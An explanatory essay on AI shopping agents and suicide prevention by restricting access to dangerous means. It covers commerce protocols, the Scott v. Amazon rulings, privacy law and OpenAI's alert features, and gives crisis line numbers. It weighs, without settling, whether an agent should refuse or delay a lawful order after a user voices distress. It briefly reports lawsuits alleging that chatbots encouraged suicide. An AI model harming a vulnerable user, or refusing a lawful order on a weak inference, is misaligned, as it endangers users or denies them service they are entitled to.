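# AI purchasing agents and restricting access to lethal means of suicide

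## What purchasing agents do and what means restriction is

A purchasing agent is AI software that finds, orders or pays for goods on a user's behalf. Means restriction is the public-health term for preventing suicide by making a method harder to reach or less dangerous. It has mostly involved manufacturers, pharmacies, shops and designers of bridges and buildings. It now also involves software, because some of the AI assistants that people confide in can also shop for them.

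A user might tell an assistant one evening that they feel hopeless and cannot see things getting better, then ask it an hour later to reorder the household medicines. The household may be running low, or the request may be connected to the earlier message. Whoever designed the assistant has already determined, knowingly or not, how it will handle the order.

Anyone thinking about suicide or worried about someone else can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans free on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Both lines are open at all hours. In other countries, the local emergency number or health service can help.

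Nobody appears to have published a trial of purchasing agents in this situation. The evidence comes from laws, pharmacies, shops and tests of chatbots, so applying any of it to purchasing agents requires an inference.

### Following one order from request to delivery

Companies have published several protocols, or technical rules for the messages that an agent and a shop exchange. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) lets assistants such as ChatGPT check out at a participating store, and Stripe's *Build the Agentic Commerce Protocol checkout endpoints* lists the data that the assistant and the store exchange. UCP's *Universal Commerce Protocol* covers the stages from catalogue search to delivery. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* deals with proof that the user agreed to the purchase.

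The table shows roughly what information each company gets when the assistant's developer, the retailer and the payment company are separate firms. "Sees" means that the data reach a company's systems, whether or not an employee reads them.

| Step | Developer sees | Retailer sees | Payment company sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's words, with earlier conversation | Nothing | Nothing |
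| Product search | The query and the results | The query, sometimes the buyer's region | Nothing |
| Basket | Items, quantities, prices | Items, quantities, contact details, address | Nothing |
| Confirmation | The basket and the fact of approval | Proof that the user approved | Proof that the user approved the payment |
| Payment | Whether it went through | A payment token and the result | Card, amount, seller, often that an agent took part |
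| Delivery | Status updates | Address, parcel, carrier | Nothing, unless there is a refund or dispute |

When the user makes the request, the language model processes the new message and any earlier conversation the product supplies. Products differ in how much they supply. In the example, the earlier conversation includes the remark about hopelessness, and no shop is involved yet.

The agent then searches a retailer's catalogue and fills a basket. Under ACP it must send the items and quantities, and it can add the buyer's name, email, phone number and delivery address. The retailer replies with prices, tax and shipping options. Stripe's documentation lists no field for the buyer's conversation with the agent. UCP's sample basket has a "context" entry containing country, postcode, currency and a short statement of intent ("travel gear"), so a developer could tell a shop a little about why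 somebody is buying. UCP's *Schema Reference* also lists a "signals" entry for authorisation and preventing abuse, which developers may not fill with the buyer's own claims. The samples contain nothing resembling a warning about the buyer's state of mind.

The user then confirms the purchase. In ChatGPT Wallet, the payment tool that OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves the purchase with, for example, a face or fingerprint scan. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) relays OpenAI's account of this step. AP2 has a similar approval screen, which must run on ordinary deterministic code with no language model involved, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. The agent passes the basket and payment details to that screen. A check that uses signs of distress (anything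 a user says or does that suggests suicidal thoughts, from an explicit statement to a weak inference) would therefore most naturally come earlier, while the agent is still searching or filling the basket.

Stripe describes a payment token that the agent creates for one amount and one seller. AP2 sends the payment side a signed record tied to the basket by a hash, a code computed from the basket that does not list its contents. According to PayPal, an earlier version of that record also shows card issuers and networks that an agent took part and whether the human was present. Under this design, a card company can learn the seller and the amount without learning which products the user bought. American Express validates ChatGPT Wallet purchases to help ensure proper authorisation (Apetrei, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*). That check has a different purpose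 from detecting suicide risk, and a distressed person who uses their own card and fingerprint has properly authorised the purchase.

The retailer ships the goods and can send the agent status updates, including one saying that the parcel is at the front door. UCP's samples include a parcel that takes two or three business days and a restaurant meal that takes about half an hour, so the time available to stop an order varies widely. ACP lets an agent cancel an open checkout, but after the sale has gone through, stopping the order depends on the retailer.

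The developer of a general assistant may thus have both the remark and the order from the example, while the online shop has only an order for household medicines that looks like any other that evening. This split is partly deliberate, because one of AP2's design principles is that each party sees only the data its role requires.

The developer also lacks information about what is already in the house, what the user bought elsewhere and whom the goods are for. A retailer where the user has an account may know more about past purchases. When a retailer runs its own assistant, the same company can hold both the conversation and the sales record. AP2 expressly allows one company to fill several or all of the roles.

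### What agents could buy at the end of 2026

In June 2026 Visa connected its payment network to ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that agents could potentially buy from any merchant that accepts Visa, and gave groceries, plane tickets and diapers as example purchases. Global News reported, however, that agents could initially use cards only at merchants OpenAI had approved, and that customers would have to approve each transaction during the beta stage.

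ChatGPT Wallet followed in November for adult US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, and by 4 December American Express and OpenAI had begun extending it to Plus subscribers who hold American Express cards. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes Walmart's partnership with Google's Gemini assistant and a Target service inside ChatGPT. Shoppers describe an occasion to the Target service, which suggests products and lets them buy them in a single checkout.

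Other shops block outside agents. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent in September, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Where an agent can shop therefore depends on commercial disputes that have nothing to do with safety, and an assistant may be able to buy at one large store but not another.

How much an agent can do without confirmation also depends on the product. ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to approve every purchase. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* describes a test of an Amazon tool that watches a product's price and buys the product when the price falls far enough. AP2 supports both arrangements. In its "human present" mode, the user approves the finished basket. In its "human not present" mode, the user signs a set of constraints beforehand, the agent later assembles and signs an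 order that fits them, and the merchant checks the order against the constraints.

The industry expects to move towards the looser arrangement. OpenAI has said that users will eventually delegate purchases entirely, within spending limits, product categories or time periods. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* quotes a Visa executive who imagined a user being offered the option to skip the check after approving a thousand purchases. The controls Visa lists include spending limits, merchant-category restrictions and approval requirements, all of which are limits that users place on their agents rather than limits that agents place on users.

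When a user approves each purchase, an assistant could respond at the time of approval. With standing permission, that opportunity may not arise. A repeat order for household goods set up on an ordinary day in March might fall due on a very bad day in May without any new request. The goods would still arrive, even though the order is no evidence of what the user intends in May.

Assistants still account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to a Bain analysis that Wahba cites, and only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. Interest in using AI to shop is much higher. In *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, Bisaha (2026) cites a National Retail Federation finding that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend, though that includes looking for gift ideas as well as buying.

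The agents are also unreliable at shopping. Visa had 22 of them shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each, and only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many trips failed because the agent didn't ask the shopper the right question. The test measured shopping skill, not safety, but an agent that handles a worrying order will also need to know what to ask.

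### The vocabulary of means restriction

Means restriction rests on the idea that many suicidal crises pass, and that a person who cannot easily reach a dangerous method during the crisis has a better chance of living through it. Five terms recur in the research:

- Means restriction: preventing suicide by making a method harder to reach or less dangerous. A city builds a barrier on a bridge.
- Method substitution: using another method because the first has become harder to reach. The barrier goes up, and a person who would have gone to the bridge attempts suicide in a different way.
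- Displacement: going to another place or seller for the same method. A customer whom one shop has refused goes to a different shop.
- Gatekeeper: a non-specialist with training in noticing suicide risk and referring the person to help. A pharmacist sees that a customer is upset, asks how they are and puts them in touch with a crisis line.
- Friction: any step that makes a purchase slower or harder without forbidding it. A shop keeps a product behind the counter, so that customers have to ask for it.

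Displacement, where people go to another seller, and substitution, where they change method, both make a restriction less effective. A rule that covers every seller deals with much of the displacement but does not reduce substitution, so substitution is the more serious doubt about a national law. A single assistant that declines an order is like a single shop, so the more immediate doubt about it is displacement.

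Measures also differ in whether they apply to everyone or are aimed at one person. A pack-size limit, which is a legal cap on how much of a medicine a shop may sell in one pack or one purchase, applies to every customer, and the seller doesn't need to know anything about them. Such a law should also cover an agent's orders, since under UCP the retailer normally remains the "merchant of record", the party that owns the sale and is financially liable for it. Other measures, such as a pharmacist quietly questioning a customer, depend on someone noticing something about that person.

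The same step can be either kind of measure. If an agent always waits until morning before ordering a certain type of product, the delay applies to everyone. If it waits only when the user has spoken of despair, the delay is aimed at that user. A universal delay needs no access to the conversation and singles nobody out, but it inconveniences many people who were never at risk. A targeted delay spares other users, but it requires the software to read private remarks for signs of danger, and it will sometimes miss people who are at risk or flag people who are not.

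Reasonable people could take three views of the order for household medicines. One is that the agent should pause or decline the purchase and direct the user to help, because it has seen signs of distress that no shop could see. Another is that the agent should apply the same limits to everyone, so that what a user confides never restricts what they can buy. The third is that an adult's lawful order is their own business, so the agent may offer support but should fill the order.

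## The case for holding back a risky order after signs of distress

The argument for pausing or declining the order for household medicines has five premises:

1. Many suicidal crises pass, so a person who gets through the worst of one may no longer want to die. (Empirical.)
2. People often settle on one method and do not readily turn to another. (Empirical, and the subject of the research on method substitution.)
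3. Methods differ in how often an attempt ends in death, so even a person who switches may be more likely to survive. (Empirical.)
4. The agent knows something that no shop knows, because the user has told it how they feel. (Partly empirical, since it depends on how well software recognises risk.)
5. Holding back costs little. (Partly empirical, and partly a judgement about how much a delay matters to an adult with an ordinary reason for buying.)

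If all five hold, an agent that has seen signs of distress should hold back an order that the user could be planning to use for suicide, and point the user towards help. Holding back might mean declining to buy the item, waiting until the next day, or asking the user about it first.

Premises 1 to 3 are the general case for means restriction. They support a pack-size limit as much as a decision by an agent. Premises 2 and 3 also cover for each other to some extent. If people seldom switch, making one method harder to reach prevents deaths directly. If they do switch, there is still a benefit as long as the restricted method is one of the more dangerous ones. (If it isn't, a restriction could do harm.)

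Premise 4 makes this an argument about agents. Without it, the other premises could justify at most a rule for every customer.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the agent's refusal will delay the person. Displacement could prevent that delay, since a user whose assistant declines an order can place it themselves on a shop's website.

Premises 4 and 5 can be combined in a rough calculation. Let p be the probability that the order is connected with suicidal intent, b the good that holding back would do if it is, and c the harm that holding back would do if it isn't. Holding back is worthwhile when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c. If b is a thousand times c, the agent should hold back whenever p is above about one in a thousand. That threshold is very low, and a remark about hopelessness an hour earlier might well be enough to put p above it. But b is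 the value of a life multiplied by the reduction in the risk of death that holding back achieves, and that reduction may be small if the same goods are sold nearby.

This creates a problem for premise 5. Refusing an order for household medicines is a minor inconvenience to an ordinary buyer, who can easily get them elsewhere, but a person at risk can get them elsewhere just as easily. If someone does most of their shopping through the agent, perhaps because they are housebound, a refusal would be more effective but also a greater burden. A defender of the argument can reply that small obstacles matter a great deal during a short crisis, even when they are easy to get round. That may be right, but the argument would then depend on another empirical claim.

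### When the user has told nobody else

An AI assistant with a vague worry about a customer cannot assume, as a shop assistant reasonably can, that the customer has family or friends who know more. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026), an NPR report, describes a woman who had confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

One case shows that this happens, though not how common it is. Premise 4 is much stronger when the user has told no one else, because no one else has a particular reason to ask how they are or to check what is in the medicine cabinet. The assistant's response may be the only one the user gets to what they said.

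Being the only party that knows gives the assistant a very good reason to take the remark seriously, give the number of a crisis line and encourage the user to tell someone they trust. It is a weaker reason to refuse the order, because refusal helps only if the order and the remark are connected and the delay does some good. An assistant could accept premise 4, respond with care and still fill the basket.

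### Scott v. Amazon

American courts have been considering a similar argument in lawsuits against Amazon. In *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), written by Justice Whitener, the Washington Supreme Court decided whether two joined lawsuits could go ahead. The families of four people who died by suicide had sued over an industrial chemical that the four had bought on Amazon's website. The families' law firm, C.A. Goldberg, counts ten such suits against the company, on behalf of the families of 28 people, in *Landmark Appeal in Amazon Suicide Cases*.

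The families made several allegations, which no jury has yet considered:

- The chemical has no household use in the form Amazon sold, and Amazon sold it to anyone, without checking age or asking for a business account.
- Parents had been telling Amazon since 2018 that people were using the chemical to end their lives. A letter from Congress later gave the same warning. Amazon went on selling it in the United States while complying with restrictions in other countries.
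- Amazon's recommendation features steered people who looked at the chemical towards other goods that would assist a suicide.
- Amazon removed customer reviews that warned about this use.

Amazon asked the trial court to dismiss the case at the outset. At that stage, a Washington court assumes the complaint is true and dismisses only if no facts consistent with it could justify compensation. The trial judge refused to dismiss, the state's Court of Appeals sided with Amazon, and on 19 February 2026 the Supreme Court reinstated the trial judge's decision. Halverson, reporting for the Seattle Times, described the ruling as unanimous. The Supreme Court allowed the claims to proceed but did not find Amazon liable.

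To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach was a "proximate cause" of harm. A superseding cause is a later, independent act that breaks the causal link between the breach and the harm. Amazon relied on a 1930 Washington case in which a taxi injured a man who later died by suicide. The court held that the taxi company was not responsible for the death unless the man had acted in delirium or on an uncontrollable impulse that his injuries had caused.

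Whitener contrasted that case with one from 1971, in which a hospital knew about a patient's suicide risk before the negligence the patient alleged. Unlike the taxi driver, the hospital had reason to expect a suicide, and guarding against one was part of its job. Because the families alleged that Amazon also knew of the risk beforehand, the court held that suicide is not, as a matter of law, a superseding cause that bars their claims. A judge therefore cannot dismiss the case on that ground before trial, although a jury may still decide that the suicides broke the chain of causation.

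The court held that a product seller has a duty to use reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable harm of selling this chemical. Foreseeability determines the scope of that duty, and the jury decides whether suicide was a foreseeable result of these sales.

Amazon objected that there was no principled way to decide how much misuse obliges a shop to stop selling a product, so a retailer might face liability after hearing of a single case. The court replied that Amazon was reading too much into a refusal to dismiss and could still raise its defences later. That answer is fair at such an early stage, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty. Designers of purchasing agents face the same difficulty in deciding how clear a user's signs of distress must be before a reasonable agent would act on them.

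A purchasing agent whose user has talked about despair has information about a particular person, as the hospital did. Amazon, by contrast, allegedly knew that some buyers of a product were using it to end their lives, but it had not identified them. The hospital had also taken its patient into its care, however, and most developers of assistants would not say they have done that for their users.

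The goods also differ. If the chemical has no household use, almost any order to a private home is concerning. Household medicines have an obvious use in nearly every home, so only the conversation could make an order for them look dangerous. In Reed Smith's *Scott If That Isn't Superseding Cause Then We Don't Know What Is*, lawyers who defend drug companies worry that plaintiffs will try to extend the ruling to medicines, many of which are dangerous in overdose. They doubt that such claims would succeed, partly because *Scott* concerned a direct seller and not a manufacturer, but online pharmacies and supermarkets are direct sellers too.

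### What the concurring judges added

Three justices wrote separate opinions, which lack the force of the court's holding but show how far its reasoning might extend. Justice González focused on the recommendations, writing that he saw no difference between an algorithm that markets dangerous goods together and a shopkeeper who puts them side by side on a shelf. An agent that suggests extra items during a conversation would be doing something similar, so a developer who thinks agents should fill any lawful order might still want them not to recommend additions to a worrying one.

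Justice Mungia would have recognised a duty not to facilitate suicide, a duty to take reasonable steps against misuse by vulnerable people, and a duty to warn. He based the duty to prevent misuse on negligent entrustment, the rule that a person may be liable for supplying an item to someone they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. In an earlier Washington case, the court held that a gun shop owner could be liable for handing a gun to a visibly drunk customer. Mungia argued that the rule also covers online sellers, because it does not require the supplier to see the customer's vulnerability in person.

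This legal idea is the closest to premise 4. It depends on what the supplier knows about the recipient, and a user's own words are better evidence of vulnerability than anything in a shopping history. They are still weaker evidence than the shop owner had in the gun shop case. He could see the customer's condition as he handed over the gun, whereas an agent may have only an ambiguous remark from earlier in the evening.

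Mungia also defended something like premise 1. He wrote that many people realise immediately after an attempt that they do not want to die, and the families alleged that all four people in the case had sought help or otherwise shown a wish to undo what they had done. The opinion offers little support for the general claim, because the source Mungia cites is an article on the ethics of involuntary hospitalisation, not a study that followed survivors. The argument also needs evidence that people who are kept from a method during a crisis are alive and glad of it later, which a change of heart after an attempt does not quite show.

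He went further and argued that a decision to die by suicide is not legally voluntary, because people make it under the duress of overwhelming pain. If he is right, filling the order can't be defended simply by pointing to the user's free choice. Justice Gordon McCloud agreed with most of his opinion but not with this. She objected to replacing a rule that suicide always breaks the chain of causation with a rule that it never does, and would let a jury decide each case. Her position seems sounder, since the court had no evidence about suicidal people in general.

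### Rulings on both sides

Three weeks after *Scott*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a similar suit in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026). The judges applied Washington law and followed the state court closely. They added that a seller can be negligent under the state's product liability act even when nothing is wrong with the product. They also held that whether better warnings would have changed the outcome was another question of fact. The decision is a memorandum, a short ruling that generally doesn't bind later courts, and the judges expressed no view on whether the families would win.

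In the federal case, Amazon won on the claim about deleted reviews. The trial judge held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars that claim, and the families did not challenge the ruling. The statute protects online services from liability for content that other people create. Judging from its wording, a developer would find it harder to use the statute to defend what its own agent writes or orders, but the Ninth Circuit did not decide that question.

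The Alabama Supreme Court has since reached the opposite conclusion, ruling that families cannot sue an Alabama company that once sold the same chemical, Fisher (2026) reported in Legal Newsline on 3 December. Two years earlier, Beasley Allen (2024), a law firm acting for four of the families, announced that their suit had survived a motion to dismiss. The firm, which represents only one side, said the company had known about the suicides since 2019 and chose to keep selling the chemical without requiring a business licence.

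The clearest arguments for sellers come from the two decisions for Amazon that *Scott* and the Ninth Circuit overturned, which the law firm Dechert summarised in 2024. The federal trial judge reasoned that a seller has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and that a missing warning cannot have caused the deaths of people who chose the product because it was dangerous. The state Court of Appeals held that nobody has a general duty to protect others from self-inflicted harm, and that intentional suicide breaks the causal chain. Both decisions applied Washington law, so they are no guide to what persuaded the judges in Alabama. They do show a disagreement that extends beyond shops, over whether the buyer's decision ends the seller's responsibility or is the very event the seller should have guarded against.

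According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Scott v. Amazon.com*, the Chamber backed the seller and urged the Washington court to reject liability when a customer intentionally misuses a product against the manufacturer's warning. A chemical company in Pennsylvania similarly told a federal judge in April 2026 that it had no duty to protect its customers' health, according to Law360's page on that case.

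Courts do sometimes hold a shop responsible for what happens after a sale. A month before its ruling on the chemical, the Alabama Supreme Court left Walmart owing $900,000 to a widow. Fisher (2026), in *Walmart fooled by fake ID, must pay $900K in fatal DUI case*, reported that an employee had failed to spot a 20-year-old's false licence, and that a drunk driver had killed the woman's husband. That sale was illegal, and the person who died was not the buyer. Legislators had already required alcohol sellers to check buyers' ages, and they can require checks for other products too or ban their sale to the public.

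### EPIC's argument about profiling

Amazon told the Washington courts, among other things, that it did not know these customers were likely to use the chemical for suicide. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, D.C., answered that claim in its *Scott and Viglis v. Amazon Amicus Brief* (2025), written with the law firm Friedman Rubin. An amicus brief is a submission from an outsider with an interest in the outcome.

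EPIC argues that Amazon collects a great deal of information about its users and uses it to understand them, nudge what they buy and control what they see. Amazon could also use these powers to notice when someone is in danger, but in EPIC's view it doesn't because it has no financial reason to, and liability would give it one. After the ruling, EPIC said it was unfair for Amazon to exploit its surveillance for its own gain while disclaiming responsibility for predictable harm.

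This argument is persuasive as a demand for consistency, but less persuasive as a claim about what Amazon knew. A recommendation system can link products that people often view together without anyone learning why they do, and a shopping history may show an interest in camping gear but nothing about despair. The court did not need the argument, because Whitener relied on the alleged warnings from parents and Congress, not on customer profiles. When the Ninth Circuit ruled, EPIC cited the same kind of warnings against Amazon's claim of ignorance.

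The argument applies more strongly to purchasing agents than to Amazon. Amazon would have had to infer a customer's state of mind from clicks and orders, while an assistant may have the user's own description of it. A developer that uses earlier conversations to choose better products can hardly claim it should not have used them when the user mentioned wanting to die. A developer could avoid this charge by giving the shopping tool no access to conversations, and liability that depends on knowledge gives companies some reason to do so. It is not obvious that EPIC, as a privacy organisation, should object.

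### Whether these duties reach an agent's developer

No court appears to have ruled in a case against a developer whose agent ordered the goods. The easiest case is a retailer that runs its own assistant, because it both sells the goods and holds the conversation. In Washington, the reasoning in *Scott* would apply to that retailer with little extension.

A developer that sells nothing is harder to hold liable, because the Washington claims rest on a statute about product sellers, and a shop that fills an agent's order normally remains the seller. A plaintiff could instead rely on the more general principle that Whitener cites, under which everyone in Washington must take reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable harm of their own acts, since placing an order is an act. Negligent entrustment might also fit, because the rule covers a person who supplies something "directly or through a third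 person". But a developer never owns or holds the goods, and an agent that buys on a user's instructions looks more like the customer's messenger than the shop's. A court could reasonably rule either way.

Plaintiffs could also argue that the assistant is itself a defective product. In May 2025, a federal judge in a Florida case let product liability and wrongful death claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, and did not accept the company's First Amendment defence at that stage (ABA Journal, *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*). *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a lawsuit from June and calls it the latest to accuse OpenAI of failing to address dangerous conversations. These claims concern what a chatbot wrote to a user, not anything it bought.

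OpenAI's defence in a different Florida case, over a mass shooting, suggests how a developer might respond to a claim about a purchase. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Amazon had also pleaded ignorance. That plea would be much weaker for a developer whose user had written plainly about suicide and then asked the same assistant to place the order. If the user had only mentioned feeling hopeless, a jury would have to decide whether a reasonable developer should have designed the agent to connect that remark with the order.

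## The privacy objection and the case for limits that apply to everyone

To connect the remark about hopelessness with the order for household medicines, an agent has to conclude that a particular person may be suicidal, keep that conclusion until the order arrives, and then act on it. The user didn't ask for any of this, and people who object on privacy grounds think shopping software shouldn't do it at all.

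A record that someone seemed suicidal is among the most sensitive that could be kept about them. It could hurt them at work or in a custody dispute months later, even if the software had misread a joke. The software would also have to examine what everybody writes to find the few people in danger. More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), and presumably most of them sometimes need to restock household medicines.

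The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people disclose information under the norms of a particular setting, and that moving it to a setting with different norms violates their privacy. She calls this theory contextual integrity. Someone who mentions despair to an assistant wants a reply. If the assistant then uses the remark to decide what they can buy, it has moved the remark to a different setting, although the software is the same. The theory explains why this might bother people even when nobody new learns anything. EPIC argued in its brief that a company that profiles its customers for profit should also use what it knows to protect them, but another privacy advocate could answer that it should profile them less.

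### Four ways to use signs of distress

The force of the objection depends on what the developer does with the information.

| Use | Who learns of the distress | What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one conversation | Nobody new | The agent links an unrelated remark to an ordinary order | Store no conclusion about the user |
| In memory across conversations | The developer, and anyone who later gets into its records | An old remark affects purchases months afterwards | An expiry date, and a record the user can see and delete |
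| Passed to a retailer | A company that has the user's name and address | The retailer adds it to a customer profile | Give the seller no reason |
| Passed to a relative or the authorities | People who may have power over the user | The relative is abusive, or police arrive without warning | The user's consent in advance |

The privacy objection is weakest when the user's remark and the order are in the same conversation. The model has to read the remark to answer it, so ignoring it a few minutes later doesn't protect the user's privacy. However, if a household shares an account, a message about pausing an order "for your safety" could reveal to a partner or teenager what the user had confided. A vaguer message avoids that, but a user who doesn't know why the agent paused the order can't correct a mistake.

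Memory is harder to judge, because some useful evidence builds up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to recognise risk from subtle cues that emerge over time, which a system that kept no record could not do. But the case for holding back rests on the premise that many suicidal crises pass. If they do, a remark from March is poor evidence about an order in October, and a developer who relies on that premise has little reason to keep the remark for long. With a short expiry date, the system would miss some people whose crises recur, but that seems better than flagging everyone else indefinitely.

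An agent that believes its user is suicidal has almost no reason to tell a retailer. It can leave the item out of the basket, and the shop sees only another abandoned search. If the shop has already accepted the order, the agent can request a cancellation without explaining why. The best argument for telling sellers is that a person refused by one shop may try another, and only a shared list would let every shop decline. But shops would then hold a register of people whom software believes to be suicidal. A list that people join themselves is much easier to defend, because nobody has to infer anything about them. Washington State, for example, lets residents file a form giving up their right to buy guns, which they can revoke after a week.

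Telling a relative or the police may bring help quickly, but it can also do the most damage, and it cannot be undone. The relative may be the cause of the distress, and a police visit can end in a hospital stay the user did not choose.

### What data-protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal their health status. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing such data unless one of ten exceptions applies.

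A developer might hope that a guess about someone's state of mind falls outside Article 9. Three rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make that unlikely:

- In 2022 the court considered a Lithuanian law under which officials' declarations of interests, with the names of their partners, appeared online. A partner's name can reveal sexual orientation, which Article 9 also covers. The court held that data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact have the same protection as the fact itself.
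- In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.
- In 2024 it held that a customer's online order for medicines that only pharmacies may sell is health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and may be for somebody else.

The 2024 ruling also complicates the privacy objection. When only pharmacies may sell a household medicine, an agent that orders it without asking questions is already handling health data. Article 9 therefore still applies to an agent that fills every order, though such an agent avoids adding a conclusion about suicide to the data.

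The exception for protecting a person's "vital interests" applies only when the person is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent", and somebody in a suicidal crisis who is typing an order is usually capable. Another exception lets governments pass laws that allow processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Britain, which kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, has such a law for safeguarding adults at risk, but it covers only those whose need for care and support leaves them unable to protect themselves. Businesses often cite their "legitimate interests" as the ground for handling ordinary data, but these are not among the exceptions. Most developers would therefore need the user's explicit consent, and the sensible time to ask is well before a crisis. The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data for longer than their purpose requires, which is a legal reason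 for an expiry date.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is more explicit about software. It protects data that identify a consumer's past, present or future "physical or mental health status", including inferences that algorithms or machine learning draw from information that isn't about health. Inferring such data counts as collecting them. A company needs the consumer's consent to collect health data, and separate consent to share them, unless doing so is necessary to provide something the consumer requested. Consumers can sue over violations under the state's consumer protection law.

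A user who asks for household medicines has not asked to be assessed for suicide risk. A developer could argue that the assessment is part of the safe assistant the user requested, but no court appears to have ruled on this. The Act makes exceptions for matters such as security incidents, fraud and illegal activity, but it does not expressly include one for vital interests, as the GDPR does.

A developer in Washington could therefore face opposing claims. After *Scott*, a family might argue that the developer carelessly ignored what the user had written, while a different user might argue under the health-data law that the developer had no right to draw conclusions from what they wrote. Asking for consent when the user first switches on shopping would answer much of the second claim. But if the user says no, the developer would have promised not to draw those conclusions and might later have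 to explain to a jury why it didn't.

### What OpenAI says about relatives and the police

OpenAI already asks for consent in advance, though for alerts and not for purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out how the feature works:

1. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring later picks up talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
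3. Trained staff review the situation, and aim to do so within an hour.
4. If the staff share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, with encouragement to check in.

The contact never sees the conversation, but OpenAI's reviewers may, and some users will mind that more. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to human review under this feature only after the user has received the warning. The company cites its legitimate interests, and in exceptional cases vital interests, as its legal grounds for handling the contact's name, email address and phone number. Information about the user's state of mind is health data, so handling it also requires an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

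The feature does nothing for people who haven't set it up. When an NPR producer opened a new account, ChatGPT didn't mention the feature, and when she asked about it, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no numbers. Parents can receive a different kind of alert through linked teenage accounts, but those alerts can also fail. In October, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of such failures.

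OpenAI's clearest statement on referring self-harm cases to the police is more than a year old. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, the company said in September 2025 that it did not make such referrals, citing privacy. It does refer some users to the police, and made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company had given no baseline for judging that number. The total also doesn't show whether OpenAI still keeps self-harm cases from the police. Users would therefore have trouble finding out what might happen if they disclosed self-harm.

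A developer could extend the Trusted Contact model to shopping. A user could choose in advance, when not in crisis, to have the agent hold certain orders overnight if the user has recently talked about suicide. That choice would provide the explicit consent the GDPR requires, and nobody else would need to be told about the order. But the hold would protect only users who had opted in, and they may not be the ones at greatest risk.

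### Whether people would stop confiding

A rule that restricts people's purchases after they confide suicidal thoughts to an agent may discourage them from confiding. The agent would then lack the information that the rule depends on, and users would miss out on a sympathetic reply and a crisis line number.

A rough calculation shows when this would matter. Suppose a supportive reply does an at-risk user s units of good, holding back the order adds h more, and a share d of these users stop confiding because of the rule. The rule does more harm than good when d × s is greater than (1 − d) × h. If holding back the order does a tenth as much good as the reply, the rule becomes harmful once about 9% of at-risk users stop confiding. If the two do equal good, the threshold is half. Nobody knows the real values, but the less good it does to hold back the order, the fewer users have to stop confiding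 before the rule does net harm.

In Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*, Professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh make a version of this argument. They write that people often speak more candidly to a computer because no human is there to judge them or feel burdened, and that this candour also depends on chatbot companies generally not calling the police. They do not measure either effect, and the figures they cite concern how people already use chatbots. In a study of more than 1,000 users of the chatbot Replika, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. In another, 13% of respondents aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental-health advice, and more than 92% of those found it helpful. These self-reports suggest that people would lose something if they stopped confiding in chatbots, but they do not show how many would stop.

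Studies from before today's chatbots come closer to answering the question. Ford and colleagues (*Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information*, 1997) randomly assigned 562 high-school students to hear different recordings of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised confidentiality, about 47% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. Warner and colleagues (*Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment*, 2011) found that American soldiers reported problems such as depression and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often on an anonymous survey as on a routine health screening.

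In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk to an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of disclosing things than those who believed a person did. This finding is relevant to human review because a user who knows that staff may read a conversation is no longer talking only to a machine.

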